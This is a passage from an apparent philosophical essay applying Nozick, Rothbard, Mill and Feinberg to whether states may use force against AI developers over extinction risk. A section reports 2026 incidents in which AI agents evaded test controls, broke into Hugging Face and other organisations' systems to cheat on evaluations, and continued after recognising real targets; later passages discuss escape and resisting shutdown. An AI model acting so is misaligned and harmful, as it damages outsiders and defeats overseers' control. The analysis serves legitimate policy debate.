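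A developer's plans matter too. Nozick's neighbour may also strike first if the other country has announced that it will attack once its army is ready. A company that promised to release its next model however dangerous it turned out to be would be like that other country. A company that promises to release the model only if it is safe isn't planning a wrong, but its promise may mean little if it has already sold the model to customers and fixed the release date. Nozick noted that a process can already be under way even if somebody still has to reaffirm an old decision, and the final safety review might do no more than reaffirm the decision to release.

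Publishing a model's weights can lead to harm through other people's decisions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Rothbard's principles protect the publisher almost completely. He thought that a man who shouts "Burn! Loot! Kill!" at a crowd isn't responsible if the crowd obeys, because each member was free to refuse. The leader of a criminal gang who gives the same order is responsible, because he is part of the plan. Rothbard also held that everyone has an absolute right to bear arms, and that the crime is using them to attack or threaten people. A company that puts its weights online for researchers and small businesses has done much less to encourage a crime than the man shouting at the crowd.

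Nozick was less forgiving towards people who persuade others to do wrong. He held that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because someone else is also responsible. If two people murder a third together, each may receive the full punishment. But most companies that publish model weights are closer to Nozick's example of someone who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, since they aren't trying to persuade anyone to commit murder. He saw that his principle, as first stated, would protect the publisher, and he left open whether it should.

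One reason to treat publishing a model's weights more strictly than arming oneself is that strangers can copy the weights, and nobody can watch every copy. Other people can watch someone who has armed himself and step in if he decides to attack. With published weights, defenders' last chance to prevent misuse by stopping one known person may come just before publication. If the model might also escape from an honest user, harm requires no further wrong decision, and the state may treat publication like deployment.

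Building data centres is the closest match to raising an army. A data centre kills nobody by itself, and its owners might use it for hospital records or weather forecasts. Training a dangerous model there takes further decisions, so under Nozick's test, the state may not use force against the builder unless he already plans to do something wrong with it. This is a problem for people who want to slow AI by limiting computing power. Data centres may be the easiest place to enforce a limit because they are large and hard to hide, but construction is also the stage at which the builder is least likely to have wronged anyone.

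### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers during tests by their developers. The most serious known case happened in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the models did this to cheat on the test.

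Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related problem on July 5 didn't understand how serious the earlier signs were, and the tests resumed.

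*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them real access. In the worst case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

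All of this happened before the developers had finished testing, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic decided to attack anyone. The break-ins would have happened even if every employee had been unalterably opposed to hacking. So, by Nozick's criterion, running such a system can be the dangerous act even during testing, and the state needn't always wait for its release before intervening.

European regulators face a similar question about where research ends. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The EU's AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some legal experts doubt the law covers them. An exemption for research is easiest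 to defend if experiments affect only people who agreed to take part, but Hugging Face had not agreed to this one.

Rothbard would easily find an overt act in these cases, because the agents invaded other people's property by using their machines without permission. He would have allowed Hugging Face to defend itself, and others to help, while the break-in lasted. He even thought a victim may treat any personal attack as potentially deadly, and may use whatever force it takes to protect property while the crime continues. On that view, the defenders would have been entitled to cut the power to the computers running OpenAI's agents.

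After the break-in, though, Hugging Face's claim is much smaller. Rothbard held that a wrongdoer loses his rights only to the extent that he has deprived someone else of theirs, so a shopkeeper may not kill a boy for stealing bubblegum. OpenAI may owe Hugging Face compensation, but it doesn't lose its right to train models because of a break-in at one company. The break-in also wasn't an attack on humanity, because the agents were looking for the answers to a test.

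An overt act that threatened everyone would have to go further than this. One candidate is a highly capable system copying itself out of its owners' reach and resisting attempts to shut it down. Another is a company restarting a system it knows has escaped before, without containing it any better. The second would be easier to act on, since it happens earlier and both the escape and the decision to restart could be proved in court. OpenAI didn't do this with the model mainly responsible for the break-in, but quarantined its weights and delayed some of its training.

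Rothbard's standard also has a practical weakness, as the incidents show. People can't respond to an overt act they haven't noticed. His typical victim can see the gun. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### Accidents and the choices of machines

OpenAI described the incident as evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". A company might excuse itself by arguing that the AI chose to break in, that this choice was the further decision in Nozick's test, and that the company therefore did no more than the publisher of the alarm plans.

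Rothbard thought an employer shouldn't be liable for an employee's wrongs unless he commanded the particular act. He criticised an English court for making a bus company pay after its driver obstructed another vehicle against definite orders. This view might seem to help the company if its AI agent is like that driver, because the company told the agent to stay inside the test and it disobeyed.

But the bus driver's victims can still sue him, while an AI agent owns nothing and can't pay anyone. The AI company also produced the agent's dispositions by training it, whereas the bus company hired a man who already had his own. A better comparison is with an owner who lets a tiger out of its cage, since nobody thinks the tiger's choice of whom to chase excuses the owner.

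Anthropic found that the three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One carried on after recognising this, one reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. An AI's choices therefore matter in one sense, since a better model did less damage. But Anthropic hadn't known in advance what each model would do. For the organisations targeted, the difference between the models was more like chance than like a neighbour's decision about whether to invade.

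This comparison would be less convincing if future AI systems became persons with rights and duties of their own. Even then, the machine's responsibility wouldn't remove the developer's, because holding one party responsible doesn't leave less responsibility for others.

The developer can also point out that he meant no harm. Rothbard quoted a test from the legal scholar Randy Barnett that allowed force only against an overt act done with "specific intent to commit a crime". That test would protect nearly every AI developer. But Rothbard added in a footnote that Barnett had since dropped the intent requirement, because what matters is whether the action is a crime or a tort.

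Rothbard gave an example in which Jones attacks Smith, who shoots back but misses and hits Brown, a bystander. Rothbard held that Smith had committed aggression against Brown, even though he never meant to hurt him. He thought Brown would have been justified in shooting Smith first, in self-defence, if he had seen the shot coming. If a man defending his own life can be an aggressor against a bystander he never meant to hurt, an AI developer with good intentions can be an aggressor too.

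Nozick was less sure about people who endanger others through no fault of their own, whom he called innocent threats. In his example, someone throws a man down a deep well while you are at the bottom. The man will survive the fall but crush you, unless you disintegrate him with your ray gun. Nozick thought the usual ban on violence against innocent people doesn't settle whether you may fire, and he left the question open.

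An AI developer has a weaker case for protection than the falling man. The developer chose his work, has heard the warnings and can stop. Stopping him also requires much less force, because the falling man would have to be killed, whereas the police could usually end the developer's project by switching off some computers.

### When waiting means waiting too long

The strongest reply to Rothbard is that by the time a threat is immediate, defence may be impossible. The legal scholar Richard Epstein made this argument when he called for an immediate attack on the Islamic State. *Rothbard on Self-Defense and War* (Gordon 2014) quotes his warning to "hard-core libertarians" that if the United States acts only against direct threats, "it may be too late". A deceptive AI system might likewise commit no overt act until it was too late to respond.

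The immediacy of a threat matters mainly as a sign that force is necessary. If an attack is a month away, you can warn the police, learn more or wait for the attacker to change his mind. But suppose a man has sworn to kill you on Friday, and on Wednesday he will lock himself in a bunker from which he can fire a missile at your house. The police refuse to help. On Tuesday the attack isn't immediate, but that day is your last chance to prevent it. It would be strange to say you must let him reach the bunker because he hasn't yet aimed the missile.

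Rothbard held that force is justified only against an overt act, but he came close to conceding an exception. He cited the nineteenth-century anarchist Benjamin Tucker in support of his rule that courts should do nothing in unclear cases. The passage he quoted, however, exempts cases where the need for force is "so imperative that we must use it to save ourselves". Rothbard didn't object to this exemption, and he never explained how it fits his demand for an overt act. Someone who thought that the next AI training run might kill everyone could fairly claim that it applies.

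However, people who are wrong can make the same claim. Anyone who wants a preventive war can say that the enemy will soon be too strong, and Epstein's argument was about a war. Also, unlike the man with the bunker, the developer hasn't sworn to kill anybody. Rothbard's standard has at least one advantage, which is that a frightened or dishonest official can't meet it just by describing a terrible future.

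As a further safeguard against such officials, Rothbard argued in a piece reprinted by Mises Daily that police may use force against a suspect before he has been convicted, but are criminals themselves if he turns out to be innocent. An official who closed a laboratory would face the same risk. He would almost always lose his case if he had to show that the project would have killed everyone, because nobody can observe what would have happened had it continued. But if he had to show only that the project was seriously dangerous, outside experts could examine the model and the company's records afterwards, and he could lose if they found no evidence of such danger.

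Nozick considered a similar argument against waiting. One group sees another strengthening its protection firm and wants to intervene, because by the time the other group does anything wrong, the first may be too weak to resist. This did not persuade Nozick, who thought it "not absurd" to hold that outsiders may not interfere, even though waiting will leave them weaker, if the early steps involve no commitment to a later wrong and the other group has good reasons for them.

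This answer rules out one common argument for stopping AI companies, which is that a company with an obedient superintelligence could overthrow governments and rule everyone. The company would still have to decide to do so, and until then it would be like a country building up its army. On Nozick's view, others may not use force against it merely because it is becoming powerful, even if they will be unable to resist it later. They could use force if they found plans for a coup.

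Nozick's argument gives much less protection to a company whose system might escape. He was protecting steps that are harmless unless somebody later decides to do wrong, whereas a training run could end in an escape without any such decision. It is more like the device with the 0.025 chance of conquest, which the neighbour may attack during the countdown. People who want to stop such a run therefore need evidence that the system could get out without anyone deciding to release it, and that it could kill people if it did. They don't need to argue that it will soon be too late. The break-ins of 2026 are good evidence that a system could get out this way, but the agents involved were far from being able to kill everyone.

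## Mill's harm principle and improbable catastrophes

Nozick and Rothbard would judge an AI developer by whether he violates anyone's rights, while the English philosopher John Stuart Mill would have asked whether the developer harms anyone. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and not merely to make him healthier or happier.

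Mill rested his case on humanity's permanent interests rather than on natural rights, and gave up any advantage he might get from "abstract right, as a thing independent of utility". He can condemn extinction more easily than Nozick can, because he can add up the harm to everyone, but he can also add up the benefits of a risk, which makes it easier for him to permit it.

Mill wrote that once someone's conduct harms other people, society "has jurisdiction over it" and may discuss whether interfering would promote the general welfare. A baker who wins all her rival's customers harms him, but Mill would allow this because competition is better for people in general. Unlike Nozick, Mill would let society consider using force to prevent a future in which machines slowly outbid people for jobs and land.

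Mill also gives companies less protection than most libertarians do. In *On Liberty*, he called trade "a social act" and based the case for free trade on its results, not on the principle of individual liberty. He objected to laws that stop people from obtaining a product because they infringe the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. So on Mill's view, an AI company could object that a sales ban wouldn't work or that it took away customers' freedom, but not that it infringed the company's own liberty.

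### Definite risks and contingent injuries

Mill's principle covers risks as well as damage. He thought a case leaves "the province of liberty" when there is "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public. A man who drinks too much may set a bad example and be less useful to society, but Mill thought society should put up with this "merely contingent" injury for the sake of freedom, unless the man neglects a specific duty or perceptibly hurts a particular person other than himself. A policeman who is drunk on duty neglects such a duty and may be punished.

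Mill used "merely contingent" for the harm done by people who mainly harm themselves and affect others only indirectly. A developer might argue that the term also covers extinction, because it would take a long chain of events, but a developer who might kill everyone endangers particular people, namely all those now alive. Mill's word "definite" makes more sense as a requirement that critics identify who might be hurt and how than as a requirement that the harm be likely. A vague fear that AI will coarsen public life fails this test, but an argument that a certain kind of system could escape and release a pathogen can pass if there is evidence for each step.

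*Herd Immunity and the Harm Principle* describes a stricter interpretation, on which the state may restrict an act only if it sets back people's interests and violates their rights, or poses "a sufficiently high risk" of doing so. This allows laws against drunk driving, but not laws that restrict drinking to make workers more productive. The interpretation still needs a threshold for risk, which Mill didn't supply. *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic* likewise points out that the harm principle doesn't settle how much risk justifies how much restriction.

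The philosopher Lucie White (2026) argues in *Free Riding on the Harm Principle* that people who describe a policy like compulsory vaccination as preventing harm should not expect wide agreement on it. Almost everyone accepts that society may prevent harm, but defending the policy on that basis requires controversial assumptions about what counts as harm, and these lose supporters. Someone who cites Mill in favour of an AI ban similarly has to defend the claim that a small chance of extinction is the kind of danger he meant.

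### The bridge and the poison shop

Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, the official should warn him and let him decide, because only the man himself can judge whether crossing is worth the risk.

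When the danger of crossing a bridge is uncertain, Mill would warn a man but not stop him, because the man risks only his own life. This reasoning does not extend to AI developers, even though nobody is certain that superintelligence would kill us. A developer is like a coachman whose passengers have begged him to stop. He is risking their lives as well as his own, and his willingness to take the risk does not settle whether they should bear it.

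Poisons are closer to AI because people can use them both to murder and for useful purposes. Mill would require sellers to label them, since any buyer would want to know that a bottle contains poison. The same reasoning makes it easy to defend a law requiring AI companies to publish the dangerous abilities they find in their models. But a label doesn't protect the people a buyer might poison. Similarly, if a company warned its customers that a model might kill everyone, the rest of the world would be no safer.

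Mill's main precaution against murder by poison was a register of sales. The seller would record the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Honest buyers could still get the poison easily, but a poisoner would find it harder to escape detection. A firm that rents out thousands of AI chips could keep similar records of its customers, which would help the police trace someone who used AI to plan a murder. The records would be much less useful against extinction, because nobody would survive to investigate. An inspector would have to read them in advance and act on them, which is considerably more intrusive than Mill's proposal.

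Mill rejected requiring every buyer of poison to have a doctor's certificate, because this would always make the poison expensive to obtain and sometimes impossible. He was more willing to license sellers of alcohol for drinking on the premises. He would give licences only to people of known good character and withdraw them after repeated breaches of the peace. But he opposed limiting the number of pubs just to make drink harder to find, since this treated working people like children. Revoking an AI company's licence after its systems repeatedly break into other people's computers would resemble the rule Mill accepted. Limiting the number of AI companies would resemble the limit on pubs he rejected if the purpose were to keep people from relying on chatbots, but not if each additional company would endanger outsiders.

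Mill also argued that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to obtain differs from prohibition only in degree and needs the same justification. By this reasoning, a tax on AI chips meant to slow development would need evidence of danger, whereas a tax meant only to raise revenue would not.

Mill thought it would be right to prohibit poisons if people used them only for murder. By this standard, a state could forbid a model whose only use was designing pandemics, but not a general-purpose model merely because a few customers might misuse it. Poison, however, harms no one until someone handles it. If a model could escape and kill people without anyone misusing it, its usefulness to honest customers would not make it safe to keep, and Mill considered guarding against accidents a proper task of public authority.

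Mill also warned that governments abuse their power to prevent crime more easily than their power to punish it, because officials can truthfully say that almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. Chemistry lessons help poisoners, and cheap computers help people train dangerous models. Mill still called crime prevention one of the undisputed functions of government, so his warning is a reason to prefer measures that burden few innocent people. One such measure is to place special restrictions on people who have already done harm. Mill would have let the law punish a man for getting drunk if the man had once been convicted of violence while drunk. A similar rule could require outside supervision of a company that had let a dangerous system escape, while leaving other developers alone.

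### Feinberg's sliding scale

Mill left open how to weigh a small chance of a great harm against the value of the activity that creates it. Joel Feinberg took up this question in *Harm to Others*, the first of his four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law. His rule is that the graver a possible harm, the less probable it needs to be to justify a ban. The value of the dangerous conduct, both to the person doing it and to others, counts against a ban.

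Feinberg's theory is in some ways narrower than Mill's. Duff and Marshall (2015) point out that it concerns only criminal law, whereas Mill's principle covers all political and social coercion. Feinberg also counted something as a harm only if it both set back a person's interests and wronged him. According to *Harm Principles*, he started from a presumption in favour of liberty that the state has to rebut. Under the definition of the harm principle that Feinberg (1986) restated in *Harm to Self*, preventing harm is always a good reason for a criminal law if the law would be effective and no equally effective measure would do less damage to other values.

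To see how the sliding scale works, let *p* be the chance of extinction, *H* the harm it would do and *B* the value of what a ban would prevent people from gaining. One simple version of the rule would allow a ban if

*p* × *H* > *B*.

Nozick's rule compares expected harm, *p* × *H*, with a fixed limit. In Feinberg's approach, the limit rises with the benefits of the activity. Feinberg was wary of formulas, however, and denied that any simple one could settle whether a risk to oneself is reasonable.

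Suppose superintelligence carries a 0.1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is $83 trillion. The table compares this with three invented estimates of superintelligence's benefits over ten years.

| Benefits lost through a ban | Value over ten years | Result at a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths prevented and $5 trillion of extra output each year | $150 trillion | Allow |
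| 100,000 deaths prevented and $1 trillion of extra output each year | $20 trillion | Forbid |
| As in the first row, but safer AI could supply 90% of the benefits | $15 trillion | Forbid |

At a 1% risk, the expected loss is $830 trillion and the rule forbids all three. But an enthusiast could also assume larger benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence prevented all these deaths for ten years, the medical benefits alone would be worth about $6,000 trillion, enough to justify a 7% chance of killing everyone.

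The last row of the table matters because many of the hoped-for benefits may not require superintelligence. In discussing risks to oneself, Feinberg asked whether there was a less risky way to reach the same goal. If narrower AI tools could find most of the same cures, a developer may count only the extra cures that superintelligence would add. If a ban would last just five years, it would cost five years of benefits, or $75 trillion in the first row. That delay would be worth it if it removed the whole 0.1% risk, but not if it only halved the risk.

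A follower of Nozick would reject the whole calculation, because the people at risk haven't consented. Feinberg's own work suggests a similar worry. He thought that outsiders can often judge how probable and serious a danger is, but that the importance of the goal is a personal matter. A climber may decide that reaching the top of Everest is worth risking his life. But a developer who decides that new medicines are worth a 0.1% chance of extinction is making that decision for everyone else too, including people who would rather wait for the medicines.

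### When any danger seems enough

The sliding scale has a serious problem when the harm is enormous and its probability is tiny. If the death of everyone alive counts as a loss of $83 quadrillion, then even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it has an expected cost of $83,000. Suppose a man brews beer in his garage, and his neighbour fears that the yeast will mutate into a plague that kills everyone. The beer isn't worth $83,000, so the state should confiscate the yeast under this rule unless the neighbour's theory has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. Few of us know enough about yeast to be that confident, and someone could invent a similar theory about almost any hobby.

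Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger says he will use magic to kill a trillion people unless you give him your wallet. You don't believe him, but if you think there is any chance he is telling the truth, he can name enough victims to make paying him seem worthwhile. In *Rules for Robots*, a report for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel tells policymakers to avoid Pascal's mugging and recognise trade-offs when they regulate AI.

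If only people now alive count, the mugger can threaten at most 8.3 billion deaths, which makes it safe to ignore his magic but doesn't protect the home brewer. The comparison with AI is unfair if the surveys of experts are even roughly right. Society already regulates driving, and a 0.1% risk of extinction is larger than an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year. The problem arises for AI only if the true risk is minute, or if the estimates are no better founded than the neighbour's fear of yeast.

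### Limits on the argument

One response is to ignore any risk below some level, such as one in a million. This spares the home brewer but, like Nozick's threshold, it permits many projects that each stay below the level and could together pose a serious risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, identifies a related problem for theories that give some reasons absolute priority over others. If preventing extinction always came first, even the slightest chance of it would override everything else, which is absurdly demanding, but if it came first only when extinction was certain, it would almost never affect a decision.

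Another way is to require some minimum of evidence before a danger counts. The neighbour would have to produce a yeast that had begun to mutate in the way he feared. People worried about AI can point to systems that broke out of their tests in 2026, though these fell far short of killing anyone. The minimum is hard to set. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) would set it quite low. It argues that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which is meant for worst cases to which nobody can assign a probability, would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Setting the minimum too high would reward companies for not testing their models, since untested models would produce no evidence of danger. The state could require tests, but it would then be using force before it had the evidence.

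Critics could also ask for a causal account that other people can check. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Because the worry concerned known reactions, their colleagues could calculate that it wouldn't happen. An argument about AI can likewise be broken into steps. Suppose disaster requires a system to acquire harmful aims, escape, gather resources and then defeat every attempt to stop it. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the total risk is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the total is 1 in 10,000. Listing the steps gives critics specific claims to dispute, but it can make the risk seem either too high or too low. A detailed story often sounds more convincing, even though every added step makes it less likely. On the other hand, you can be confident that a chess champion will beat you without being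 able to say how, and a real disaster might likewise follow a route that nobody had described.

Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests asking not only how probable a harm is but also how normal it would be, which roughly means whether it could happen without special explanation. If someone texts while driving at 100 miles an hour and hits a pedestrian, nobody wonders what went wrong, but if a well-maintained plane falls on a farmhouse, investigators look for a cause. A plague from a garage brewery would need a great deal of explaining, but it would hardly be surprising if a company that didn't know how to control a superintelligence lost control of it. However, a developer who trusts his safeguards would say that an escape does need explaining, and there is no history of superintelligences to show who is right. The test can also count a very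 improbable harm as normal. If a machine draws one of a million numbered balls and a bomb goes off when it draws number 7, that draw needs no more explanation than any other.

Finally, the state can compare the danger with the risks of the ban. Confiscating the yeast might stop the brewer from discovering a microbe that would have prevented a plague, but that story is as baseless as his neighbour's, so the two roughly cancel out. For AI, a ban might leave superintelligence to less careful developers working in secret or abroad, or delay a medicine that people will need in a pandemic. These are serious possibilities, but a company can exaggerate them as easily as its critics can exaggerate the risk of extinction, so both need the same standard of evidence. The legal scholar Gregory Keating argues that it is reasonable to take greater precautions against severe and irreparable injuries than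 against mild ones that can be fully repaired. This gives the state some reason to lean towards caution, since it can usually repeal a mistaken ban but cannot reverse extinction.

### Applying the principle to AI

Few works apply Mill directly to AI, and most of those concern everyday uses. You On AI Field Guide's *The Harm Principle Applied to AI* argues that the principle protects users from paternalistic restrictions but requires AI systems to be accountable, because they affect other people. It doesn't address how probable a harm must be for the principle to apply.

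*'Remote Harms' and the Two Harm Principles* (Duff and Marshall, 2014) more usefully distinguishes two versions of the harm principle. On the first, the state has good reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes harm or risks causing it. On the second, it has good reason to criminalise any conduct if doing so would efficiently prevent harm. The first could cover training a superintelligence that might escape, but usually not building an ordinary data centre. The second could cover the data centre too, and perhaps selling chips or teaching people to program, if banning them would prevent enough harm. Mill seems closer to the first when he requires that the conduct itself be likely to produce evil for someone else. But he also supported making honest shopkeepers keep a register of poison sales, so he was willing to impose small burdens on people whose own conduct was harmless.

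Other writers think the danger is too speculative for the law to address. *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) finds an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. It says the risks are neither imminent nor probable, which makes them hard to identify. It adds that national rules might give rogue states an advantage over democracies, and that international rules would fail because no country could verify that others had stopped forbidden research. It argues that governments should instead subsidise AI that poses no existential risk, since this would also build knowledge of the dangers.

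The claim that the risks aren't imminent was easier to defend in July 2022, before ChatGPT, than it is now. On Feinberg's scale, a harm as grave as extinction can justify a ban even when it is improbable. The point about verification is stronger, because Feinberg's principle supports a criminal law only if the law would be effective. If a ban merely moved research to a hidden laboratory, it would restrict liberty without preventing the harm. But as long as training the most capable models takes huge data centres, inspectors only need to find those data centres.

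## Whether people not yet born have rights against extinction

Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent future generations from being born. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think the deaths of billions are only part of what would be terrible about it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds the loss of human history, heritage and "our potentially glorious future". If humanity survived for another million years at its present size, there would be more than 10,000 future people for each person alive today.

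A rights theory can count the loss of humanity's future only if someone has a claim against it. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (Steiner and Vallentyne 2009) treats justice as what people owe one another, and sets aside duties owed to no one in particular. On this definition, an act can be very wrong without being unjust. A man who burns his own Rembrandt, for example, may be doing something terrible, but he violates nobody's rights. Likewise, a libertarian might think the loss of humanity's future a tragedy and still deny that anyone may use force to prevent it. Whether future people have rights also affects whom developers would have to pay for the risk, since Soares left open whether apocalypse insurance should cover them.

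Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, who asks whether the people an act affects could reasonably object to it. Nozick's theory can include both, since he thought the general fear some boundary crossings cause is a reason to forbid them.

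### Nobody left to wrong

The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that makes everyone now alive as well off as possible but leaves them infertile. If everybody freely took it, humanity would die out in about a century without anyone being killed. Libertarians have no grounds for stopping them. Steiner and Vallentyne point out that nobody owes it to a possible person to bring her into existence, however wonderful her life might be. If she never exists, she never acquires the features that would give her rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* likewise finds it implausible that anyone has a right to exist.

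The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks extinction is the worst outcome that could realistically happen, and that Glover's case helps show why. If taking the pill makes things worse, it must be because of the people who would have had good lives, and who therefore matter for their own sakes. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, agrees that merely possible people matter and that a happy life would benefit them. But she argues that this doesn't mean all their losses count. On the view she defends, a loss counts against a possible future only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that future.

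This would explain why most people think it wrong to have a child who will be miserable, but not wrong to decide against having a happy one. McMahan finds these views inconsistent, since both children have a great deal at stake. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists and suffers in the future her parents chose, while the happy child doesn't exist in the future his parents chose.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) defends the possibility that future people have a claim to exist. It argues that existence can be good for someone even if it isn't better for her than never existing, and that her claim need not be equivalent to the claims of people who already exist. But libertarians would need a claim that others may enforce. If a couple has decided against a third child, an enforceable right to exist might let the state overrule them. A defender could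 hold that the claim is too weak to override the couple's self-ownership but strong enough to bind an AI developer. He would then have to say whether murdering a childless couple also wrongs every child they would have had.

Delayed disasters are different because they can wrong people born after the act that causes them. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. He has harmed her even though she didn't exist when he left the glass. If an AI system hid for 40 years and then killed everyone, about 5 billion of its victims might have been born after its release, and they would have rights by the time it killed them. If it killed everyone tomorrow, it would wrong none of those people, because they would never exist. Oddly, such a disaster wrongs more future people the longer it takes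 to arrive.

### Rights for people who cannot yet choose

Many libertarians have a further difficulty because they hold the choice theory, on which a right protects its holder's choices. If you have a right that I stay off your lawn, you can insist on it or let me cross. A woman born in 2150 can't insist on anything from people who died before her birth, or release them from a duty, so the choice theory gives her no rights against them. On the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interests, so she wouldn't need to be able to demand or waive anything to have one.

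According to Steiner and Vallentyne, libertarians have always relied on the choice theory of rights and have usually taken it to mean that only people who can make fairly rational choices have rights. That excludes young children as well as the unborn. Nozick based rights on abilities that babies lack, such as guiding one's life by an overall plan. *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* points out that he never argued against rights that protect interests. But the interest theory might let others force a smoker to quit for his own good, and Steiner and Vallentyne know of no libertarian who accepts the theory.

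They also describe a hybrid, the choice-prioritising theory. If you have a right that I not do something to you, I wrong you by doing it if you have validly refused, or if you haven't validly consented and it is against your interests. An adult smoker's refusal is therefore decisive, but a baby can neither refuse nor consent, so her interests decide. This theory is a good option for a libertarian who thinks that killing a baby violates the baby's own rights. If he accepts it, he should accept that future people can have rights too, because they will have interests.

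One objection is that people who don't exist now can't have rights now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they don't need rights now, because they will have rights later and our present actions can violate those rights then. Steiner and Vallentyne give the example of someone who sets a time bomb today that will kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow. They think he at least arguably violates her rights, even on the choice theory, because she has a right not to be killed when the bomb goes off.

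It also doesn't matter that nobody knows who the victims will be. As Parfit points out, if you shoot an arrow into a distant wood where you should know there might be people, not knowing whom you hit is no excuse.

### Different policies, different people

A government's decision on whether to pause AI development for ten years would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit argued that if your parents hadn't conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed. Large policies therefore change who is born, and after a century or two there may be nobody alive who would have existed whichever policy was chosen. Even a student exchange can have this effect. The European Commission found that the EU's Erasmus programme may have led to the birth of more than a million babies.

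This produces what Parfit called the non-identity problem. In his main example, a community uses up its natural resources and lives slightly better for two centuries. Life is then much worse for many centuries than it would have been if the community had conserved them. But the people born in those later centuries still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed under conservation. The community's choice seems bad, but not bad for any of them. An AI company that left the world poor and polluted in 2300 could likewise argue that it had made no one alive then worse off.

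A critic might reply that the people of 2300 have a right to opportunities as good as their ancestors', and that it is wrong to create people whose rights nobody can fulfil. Parfit doubted that this was a complete answer. He described a man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thought the man could waive any right he might have had to a better start in life. He conceded that not everyone would waive such a right, which leaves some room for an objection based on rights.

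Parfit thought using up the resources was just as objectionable as it would have been if the same people had existed either way. His reason was that other people could have lived better lives. Libertarians may agree, but they can't use this reason to justify force, because people who never exist have no rights to enforce.

The non-identity problem is a much weaker defence of killing someone. Suppose an AI project changes when Lena's parents meet, and the resulting system kills her when she is 30. Without the project she would never have lived, and thirty good years may be better than none. But she also owes her existence to her parents, and that doesn't entitle them to kill her. If the company could have shut the system down during those thirty years, it could have respected her right to life. There was no such alternative for the man who wrote to *The Times*, because he could never have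 had an older mother.

### Leaving enough for others

Libertarians also disagree about what each generation may do with land, minerals and other things that nobody made. Locke thought people could take such things for themselves if they left enough and as good for others, a condition known as the Lockean proviso.

Some right-libertarians, including Rothbard, reject any such condition. Steiner and Vallentyne find this implausible, because it implies that one person could, without injustice, destroy the world before anyone else had claimed any of it. Nozick accepted a weak proviso, under which nobody may be worse off than if the thing had remained unowned. The proviso still applies after the owner acquires the property, so if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may no longer charge whatever he likes. Similarly, if a company bought most of the world's farmland for data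 centres, it might not have the right to keep out hungry people born fifty years later.

Left-libertarians ask for more. Steiner and Vallentyne think each person should have an equally valuable opportunity to use natural resources. If ten people own resources worth 90 units and twenty more people will be born later, each of the ten may hold 9 units until the others arrive, but then only 3. The limit covers use as well as ownership, since someone who owned no land could still ruin it for everybody. People who use more than their share can make up for it by leaving useful technology or knowledge. Steiner and Vallentyne suspect that people today do this on average, though they call the claim speculation.

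But if the twenty are never born, the first ten may keep all 90 units, so even this demanding version of the proviso does not protect the unborn from extinction. The proviso is more useful against a permanent collapse. If an AI disaster left a few million survivors on ruined land, their grandchildren would have much less than a fair share. A left-libertarian could count this as an injustice, but would still need an answer to the non-identity problem, which Steiner and Vallentyne set aside.

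### Claims through the living

A girl born this year might still be alive in 2100, so a disaster then could violate the rights of someone who already exists. If young children have rights, extinction would violate the rights of about two billion people under 15. Their claims don't depend on anyone surviving, because they would be among the victims. But these claims cover only about the next century.

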